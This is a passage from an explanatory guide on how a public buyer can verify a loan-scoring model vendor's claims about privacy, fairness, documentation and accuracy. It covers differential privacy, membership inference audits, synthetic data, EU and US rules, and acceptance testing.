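A survey can satisfy the definition without any machine learning. Suppose each person asked whether they have ever missed a payment tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has missed a payment as from someone who has not, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. A single answer is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the totals are still useful for estimating how many people have missed a payment. If 40% of a large sample say yes, the true share is about 30%, because 3/4 × 30% + 1/4 × 70% = 40%.

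When δ is 0, e^ε is the largest likelihood ratio that anything about the model could provide for or against one person's membership. *That which we call private* (2019) gives the resulting limit on membership inference:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits an attack's true positive rate to 0.27%. An ε of 8 gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. A companion inequality in *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) sets a minimum share of members that an attack must miss, but at an ε of 8 it lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

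| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Most members an attack can catch at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Highest chance of membership, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

A large ε leaves room for leakage but doesn't show that the model leaks. Aerni and colleagues compared the five defences with a differentially private training method tuned for accuracy. Its ε was so large that the formal guarantee was worthless, yet none of the five could compete with it. The noise added during training probably helps in practice even when nobody can prove much about it. But a vendor with an ε of 8 must then rely on attack tests for evidence, just like a vendor with no guarantee.

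Attack tests can also disprove a claimed privacy guarantee, but they cannot confirm one. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that an audit gives a lower bound on the true ε. If an attack catches 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio of the two rates is 50, so ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9 (ignoring δ and sampling error). That would refute a vendor's claim that ε is 1. If the attack caught only 0.2% of members at the same false positive rate, the lower bound would be about 0.7, which is consistent with a true ε of either 1 or 8.

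Some guarantees instead limit an attack's average success, and they protect less than they appear to. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) considers a guarantee that an attack's true positive rate will never exceed its false positive rate by more than 10 percentage points. No attack could then be more than 55% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. But the guarantee alone would still allow an attack to identify 10.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A second calculation for the same training runs lowered that figure to 0.92% or less, so it is worth asking for a limit at low false positive rates.

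### What to ask about epsilon

NIST published its final advice on such claims in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. The draft version arranged the considerations in a pyramid. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top, factors that can undermine the guarantee are in the middle, and basic data security is at the bottom. Each level depends on those below it. For the loan model, this suggests four questions:

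1. What does the guarantee protect, one record or one person? If it gives each record an ε of 1 and an applicant has eight records, the limit for that applicant is an ε of 8.
2. What are ε and δ, added up over everything the vendor has released from the same data? A procedure that published one complete record, chosen at random from 10,000, would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of 1/10,000. So δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.
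3. What did the vendor leave out of the calculation? It may have chosen features or settings by looking at the raw data. The 0.60 baseline on the SHAP chart is also an average of real applicants' scores, and the guarantee may not cover it.
4. Who can see the raw data? Noise in the model does nothing for an unprotected copy of the training records.

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *We Need a Standard* that organisations often don't fully disclose the privacy guarantees of their real deployments. They asked experts what a privacy label should contain. Most wanted protection for each person, not each record, and five considered an ε of 4 or less common or ideal. One said that anything above 10 was "basically no privacy", while another accepted values up to 20 for data with many features.

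According to *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, suggested values of ε such as 0.01 or 0.1, and sometimes ln 2 or ln 3, whereas the US Census Bureau chose 39.91 for the 2020 census. The US Commerce Department has since banned added noise in the bureau's statistics, as Desfontaines reports in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that when ε is large, the label "differential privacy" can imply a guarantee that the method doesn't provide.

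A small ε also makes a model less accurate, because it requires more noise. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the NIST guidelines, notes that small groups stand out more and may need more noise. The city would therefore want to see the model's accuracy for small groups after private training.

### Why distance does not prove anonymity

The vendor might offer the city synthetic applications to use in its own tests. These come from a generator, a model trained to imitate real records. Vendors often support claims that such data is anonymous with the distance to the closest record, which measures how far each record is from its nearest neighbour in another dataset. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes this metric as popular and easy to interpret, and says it is meant to catch generators that output slightly altered training records.

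*ReMIA* (2026) describes one version of the test. For each training record, the tester finds the nearest synthetic record and the nearest real record held out from the generator's training. If the synthetic record is closer for significantly more than 50% of training records, the generator is leaking.

This is an average, so it can miss the same ten people as before. If the generator copies 10 of its 10,000 training records exactly and leaks nothing about the others, the share will be about (10 + 4,995)/10,000, or 50.05%, and chance alone would typically move it by half a percentage point. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses another common version, which counts the synthetic records that are unusually close to a real one. If the cut-off is set so that 5% of real records fall below it, the tester expects about 500 of 10,000 synthetic records to qualify,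 and ten more would be hard to notice.

A search for exact copies would catch those ten, but a record can leak even when no synthetic record is close to it. Suppose the training data include one lighthouse keeper, and the generator can only produce occupations that appear in those data. A synthetic lighthouse keeper might differ from the real one in 15 of 20 features, while the nearest real applicant differs in 12. The distance test would count the real keeper as safe, yet anyone who knows the area would be able to tell from the synthetic record's occupation that the keeper's record was in the training data.

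*The DCR Delusion* (2025) found this kind of leak in synthetic census data. Values unique to one person exposed that person, even though the synthetic records stayed far from the real record because other features dominated the distance. The study found no clear relation between distance and vulnerability to membership inference, in either older generators or newer diffusion models. It concludes that distance is unsuitable even for comparing the privacy of two synthetic datasets. A small distance can also be a false alarm. If a thousand applicants share the same income band, age band and postcode, a synthetic record could match one of them without revealing anything.

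A better test is to train the generator repeatedly, with and without one person's record, and see whether an attacker can tell from the synthetic data when the record was included. Testing everyone this way would take a lot of computation. *ReMIA* picks the record furthest on average from its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that unusual people are the most exposed.

Passing this test would still not show that the generator is safe. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, object that researchers, companies and regulators mostly judge anonymity one dataset at a time, although the trained model can also leak. If the generator produces a lighthouse keeper once in every 50,000 records, a set of 10,000 has an 18% chance of containing one, and ten such sets together have an 86% chance. Differential privacy would limit the leakage from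 the generator and everything it produces, but Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, still consider attack tests crucial before release.

### Explanations that reveal data

Buyers often ask for both explanations and privacy, and the two can conflict. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient explanations can leak significant information about who was in the training data. A model's predictions are often more confident on records it was trained on. As *DeepLeak* (2026) explains, small changes to such a record hardly affect the output, so its attributions tend to be small and similar to each other. An attacker can use this pattern as evidence that a record was in the training data.

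*DeepLeak* also describes attacks that reconstruct a person's private inputs from Shapley values. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks on leading commercial machine-learning services. In the refused applicant's chart, for example, anyone who knows the average income and how much each extra $1,000 adds to the score can work back from the −0.12 for income to the applicant's $18,000. The applicant already knows this figure, but a journalist or contractor who received the chart without a name could learn it this way.

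The city's own checks can also expose personal data, because an examiner needs the reference data to recalculate a SHAP value, and that data may be real people's applications. The city could limit the risk by giving each applicant only their own chart and letting an examiner see the reference data under a duty of confidentiality. Any membership test should also give the attacker the explanations that users will receive, because a model that passes when the attacker sees only its scores could fail when the attacker also sees the charts. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) examines whether differentially private training can protect explanations without reducing accuracy too much.

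### What European regulators accept as evidence

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) asks them to assess case by case any claim that a model contains no personal data, rather than assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihoods of extracting their data from the model and of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The ten exposed people in the earlier example would defeat a claim of anonymity, whatever the average accuracy.

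The opinion lists evidence that regulators may consider, though no item is decisive:

- how the developer chose and reduced the training data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy
- code reviews and audits showing that the developer carried out its plans
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, with details of who ran them, when and how
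- documents on the remaining risks, including those given to whoever deploys the model

The EDPB states that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the safeguards were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. So a model card that merely states that the model holds no personal data would not be enough.

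In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft may be revised after a consultation that ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Once final, the guidelines will replace the 2014 advice on anonymisation that Opinion 28/2024 told regulators to use. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that, under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Synthetic applications might be anonymous for the city but not for the vendor, which still has the originals.

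Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something meaningful about that person from it. Data that fail one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but they need further analysis. The third criterion covers AI models and synthetic data. One way to check it is to compare what someone could infer from versions of the data made with and without the person's record. Differential privacy limits how much these versions can differ, so a small ε for each person should be useful evidence here, although the draft does not set a threshold.

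The comparison also distinguishes a loss of privacy from ordinary prediction. If a model shows that people with several missed payments often default, the city can infer something about a new applicant whose record was never in the training data. The EDPB does not count this inference against the model's anonymity, because it does not rely on that applicant's record.

An attack can succeed under the draft even if it works against only one person, provided the attacker can be confident enough to treat that person differently. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which. That does not violate the third criterion, but an attack that names ten applicants with certainty probably would.

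## What public buyers ask for and what they can verify

A privacy regulator in the EU can rule against a developer whose documents do not support its claims. The city has a comparable power until it signs the contract, because it can refuse to buy the loan model unless it gets the evidence it wants. Public buyers have mostly used this power to ask for documents.

### Official toolkits

Governments and international bodies publish many tools for assessing AI, including questionnaires, step-by-step procedures and software. In 2023, Kaye and Dixon surveyed a sample of these tools for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. The sample included self-scoring forms from Canada and Dubai, testing software from Singapore, and a purchasing process from ChileCompra, Chile's procurement directorate. Kaye and Dixon compared the measures in these tools with research on fairness and explanation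 published between 2017 and 2023.

More than 38% of the toolkits in the review mentioned, recommended or used SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule in ways that the research called into question. Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that the researchers examined 18 toolkits closely, so the figure probably means 7 of the 18. Six referred to SHAP or LIME. The sample was small and not random, and a brief mention counted as much as software that runs the method. The review is good evidence that these methods had reached official guidance by 2023, but it does not measure how many buyers relied on them.

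Kaye and Dixon objected that SHAP and LIME usually explain a single output, but people may mistake that for an explanation of the whole model. They also traced how the four-fifths rule had spread beyond US employment law. Aequitas, a fairness tool from the University of Chicago, uses or refers to the rule, and Singapore's financial regulator mentions Aequitas in its method for assessing fairness. Kaye told Andrews that the researchers didn't know enough about the Singaporean method to judge how much the rule affected it.

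The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a large catalogue of such tools, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which Dixon had helped to create. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 entries that used or mentioned the questionable measures, and Andrews gives the number as 15. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, agreed with the concerns but said that the OECD could not vet every tool and was working on a way for people to report problems. The catalogue now carries a disclaimer that the OECD and its members have not vetted or endorsed its contents. If the vendor mentions that its explanation software is listed there, the city should give this no weight.

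### What US federal agencies request

US federal agencies that buy language models have had to follow memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), since December 2025. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget to carry out an order by President Trump that these models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

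Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. Vought expects a card to summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores, and remarks that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. Agencies can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, the model's standing instructions, and details of any changes a reseller has made. Where practicable, they should avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers set in training).

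Most agencies probably lose little by following the advice about weights. Specialist evaluators can learn things from a model's internals that queries would miss, but few purchasing departments have such people, and an agency that buys access to a language model can already send it prompts. A bigger weakness is that M-26-04 does not itself require an agency to send any prompts of its own before buying, although it builds on older memoranda about buying and using AI. The cards may also contain little about risk, since most of the companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed no risk test results at release.

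Vought tells agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This seems more useful than asking for a card. A vendor with a biased model loses nothing by writing "reviewed for fairness" on a public document, but it could lose a contract that contains the same statement, so it has a reason to leave it out. An agency that buys through a reseller may still get incomplete answers, because the reseller knows only what the developer chooses to share. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

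### US health software and the end of a model card rule

In US health care, the government went further than requesting cards and, from January 2025, required makers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in it, such as a sepsis alert. These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how its makers had validated it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes how the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished this requirement in a rule called HTI-5. The rule also ends a duty to manage the tools' risks.

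HTI-5, proposed in December 2025, is now final. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the rule was published on 28 October 2026 and that most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed only 14 and revised seven others. One of those seven contained the model card requirement, which ONC dropped as planned.

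ONC gave four reasons in its proposal, which the California Department of Justice (2026) answered in a letter opposing the change.

| ONC's reason | California's answer |
|---|---|
| Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards | Hospitals told its investigators that they wanted clear information from vendors |
| The expected savings and benefits have not appeared | ONC offered no evidence for this beyond the lack of published research |
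| Other companies selling health AI do not have to supply cards | Nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, so the standard still matters |
| Removing the requirement will promote innovation | Hospitals will adopt tools more readily if they can trust them |

On the first point, ONC wrote that no public evidence showed that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one of the required facts. This lack of evidence means less than it seems to, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year and hospitals have little reason to publish records of which screens their staff open. ONC is probably right that few clinicians read a card while treating a patient, but some commenters pointed out that the main readers are the committees that decide whether a hospital should buy a tool. A large majority of comments opposed the change, according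 to Nonalgorithmic.

California's evidence is not very strong either. The state cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to think so, and saying so takes no effort. Thirty-six health systems put the coalition's own model cards into use, which is better evidence of demand because adopting a card takes work. Neither the survey nor the adoption figure shows that a card led a hospital to reject a bad tool. The California Department of Justice accepts that some hospitals find cards hard to use, but argues that ONC should have improved the cards instead.

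The strongest case for model cards may be the letter's example of a flawed tool for choosing patients who need extra care. The tool predicted patients' future healthcare costs and used them as a measure of medical need. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients, and the tool passed them over. It could have predicted costs very accurately and still had this fault. A card that plainly stated what the tool predicted would have given a careful buyer the chance to notice the fault.

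ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, argues that developers will have more time for what hospitals need and that easier certification will increase competition. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, covers the whole rule, so it does not show whether the cards were worth their cost.

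Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so for each purchase and each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital, which used to get the same information as everyone else under the certification rule, may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### Documentation duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must prepare technical documentation on its design, data, testing and limits. The provider must also give customers instructions that include the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The technical documentation is for regulators, so a city buying such a system in the EU could count on receiving only the instructions.

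The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, including a duty to supply information to companies that build on those models. A city can avoid relying on any of these dates by requiring the documents it needs in its contract.

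### What hospitals and Medicare could check

California's letter also describes how hospitals check the tools they buy. In August 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision-making software. Many reported that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, because vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

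The last finding is the most worrying because a hospital that has a tool's recommendations and its own patient records can compare the recommendations across groups, even if the vendor is secretive. The letter does not give the number of hospitals or how many reported each problem, and hospitals answering a law enforcement agency may have preferred to blame their vendors. Still, the letter is direct evidence that buyers accepted assurances they could have partly tested.

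A Medicare pilot shows that a buyer's own records can reveal problems with its vendors. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses AI from six vendors in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate after clinician review was 84%.

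If the clinicians never overturned an approval, they approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). The AI may have passed doubtful cases to clinicians by design, so this is not necessarily its error rate. But an official who saw only a vendor's accuracy figure would not have known how much the result depended on the clinicians. Nonalgorithmic also points out that vendors are paid partly according to how much money denials save, so officials had good reason to keep their own count.

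### An acceptance test for the loan model

The city could do something similar before it pays for the loan model by running an acceptance test, a set of trials that a product must pass before the buyer accepts it. The contract would have to give the city query access, perhaps through a test account, and both sides would agree in advance on what counts as a failure.

Suppose the city wants to know whether an applicant's recorded sex can change a decision. It draws 300 recent applications at random from its own files and submits each one twice, changing only the sex. A failure is any application that the model would approve in one version and refuse in the other. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n applications is

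(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of applications, the chance of no failures in 300 applications is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so a result with no failures puts the rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For n applications, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

The same clean result is much less informative about small groups. About 80% of the city's applicants earn less than $20,000. Suppose that 5% are over 70.

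| Group | Applications tested | Failure rate that a clean result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 300 | Above 1.0% |
| Income below $20,000 | 240 | Above 1.2% |
| Income of $20,000 or more | 60 | Above 4.9% |
| Over 70 | 15 | Above 18% |

If sex changed the decision for one in ten applicants over 70, the test would find no failures among those 15 people 21% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1% in this group, the city would need to test 299 of them, which would take a random sample of about 6,000 applications. A separate sample of older applicants would be better. With 59 of them, the city could rule out a failure rate above 5%.

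A test that allows no failures can also reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 applications. The city could instead test 473 applications and allow one failure. This gives the same 1% limit, and the good model would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%.

The vendor must not choose the applications or see them beforehand. If the model fails and the vendor corrects it, the city needs a new sample, since the vendor may have fixed only the cases that failed. Repeated attempts weaken the test even with new samples. A model with a failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

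### Accuracy and approval rates

Accuracy needs a different calculation because nobody expects a model to predict every repayment. If the fund made loans before it bought the model, it already knows who repaid. Suppose the model scores 300 of these old loans and is right about 198 of them, or 66%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 71%, so chance cannot explain the difference from the 84% on the model card. If the sample included 15 borrowers over 70 and the model was right about 10, the interval for that group would run from 38% to 88%, which includes both the vendor's figure and accuracy below 50%. The old loans also exclude applicants the fund's staff refused.

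The paired test of sex cannot detect proxies such as career breaks, so the city should also compare approval rates for men and women among the 300 recent applicants. With 150 men and 150 women and approval rates near one half, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points could be due to chance. Fairness measures can conflict, so the city needs to choose one before it sees the results.

The formula for the paired test also applies when the language model is tested on pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's religion. If changing the religion reversed the decision in 4% of pairs, a test of 300 pairs would almost certainly include at least one reversal, while a test of 15 pairs would include none 54% of the time.

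### Checking that the model stays the same

A result for version 3.2 does not carry over to version 3.3, so the contract should name the version that passed and require notice before the vendor replaces it. Vought similarly suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features to a language model.

The city can check for changes itself by keeping the 300 applications and their scores, then occasionally resubmitting the applications without warning the vendor. A fixed ensemble of decision trees should return exactly the same scores. If all 300 match, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar applicants would now get a different score. If any differ, the vendor should explain why, and the city should repeat the whole acceptance test with new applications. This check is less clear-cut for a language model whose wording varies from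 run to run, so the city would have to compare how often its recommendations changed.

Even an unchanged model can become less accurate if the applicants change, for example after a large local employer closes. The city would need to repeat the accuracy test as new loans fall due.

### Matching evidence to claims

Different questions about the model call for different evidence, and only some of that evidence can come from a document.

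| What the city needs to know | Evidence that bears on it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What would have changed this applicant's result | Scores for altered versions of the application | Changes that nobody tried |
| Whether recorded sex alone affects decisions | Pairs of applications that differ only in sex | Effects of features associated with sex |
| Whether men and women get similar results | Approval rates by group for the city's own applicants | Whether a difference is justified |
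| How accurate the model is for the city's applicants | Scores for old loans with known outcomes, by income and age | Applicants whom the fund refused |
| Whether the model in use is the one that passed | A fixed version and repeated scores for the same applications | Changes that affect very few people |
| Whether training records could leak | Attack tests, and the value of epsilon for each person | Attacks nobody tried, if epsilon is large |
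| What the vendor designed the model for and warns against | The model card and the contract | Whether the vendor's statements are true |

The city can answer the first two questions with little more than query access. For the next two, it also needs its own cases and information about each applicant's group, which it may not have recorded. Only the vendor can supply the evidence about training records, because the city does not know whose records they are.

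The table omits SHAP and LIME charts because the city does not need them if it can get the scores. The charts could still help the city decide what to test first.

When the city reports its own results, it should record who chose the cases, what access the testers had and which version they tested, as an audit card would.

### Costs and objections

The paired test requires 600 scores, which a tree ensemble can produce in seconds, so most of the cost is staff time. If an employee needs ten minutes to prepare each application and check the result, 300 applications take 50 hours. Testing accuracy also requires someone to find the old loans and enter them in the vendor's format. This is far cheaper than Amsterdam's welfare project, though Amsterdam was building its own model. A small fund might reasonably decide that a full test costs too much for a model that handles only a few dozen loans a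 year. It would also have too few applicants for a good test, and might do better to let its staff decide or to use a model simple enough to read.

An acceptance test does not require the vendor to disclose its formula or training data. Vendors are still likely to object that testing exposes trade secrets, as the hospitals in California were told about documentation. If a vendor fears that the city, or a competitor working with the city, might use queries to copy the model, it can limit their number. The limit should still allow a few thousand queries, because small groups need separate samples and tests may need to be repeated.

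Makers of certified health software complained to ONC that their competitors did not face the same requirements. This objection has some merit when a rule covers only part of a market, but much less when a city sets a condition in a call for bids, because the city can apply the same test to every bidder.

A fixed version is harder for vendors to accept. A company that serves many customers may update its model for all of them at once, and a customer who insists on the old version could be left with a known fault. The city could allow urgent corrections, provided it can test the new version promptly and go back to the old one if the new one fails. A reseller may be unable to promise even this if the developer changes the underlying model without notice. The city would then have to rely more on its own repeated checks.

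Some vendors will refuse to allow any testing. If vendors with biased models refuse more often than others, a refusal should make the city less confident that the model is even-handed. The change may be small, because a company's lawyers might refuse such requests from every customer without knowing how the model would perform.
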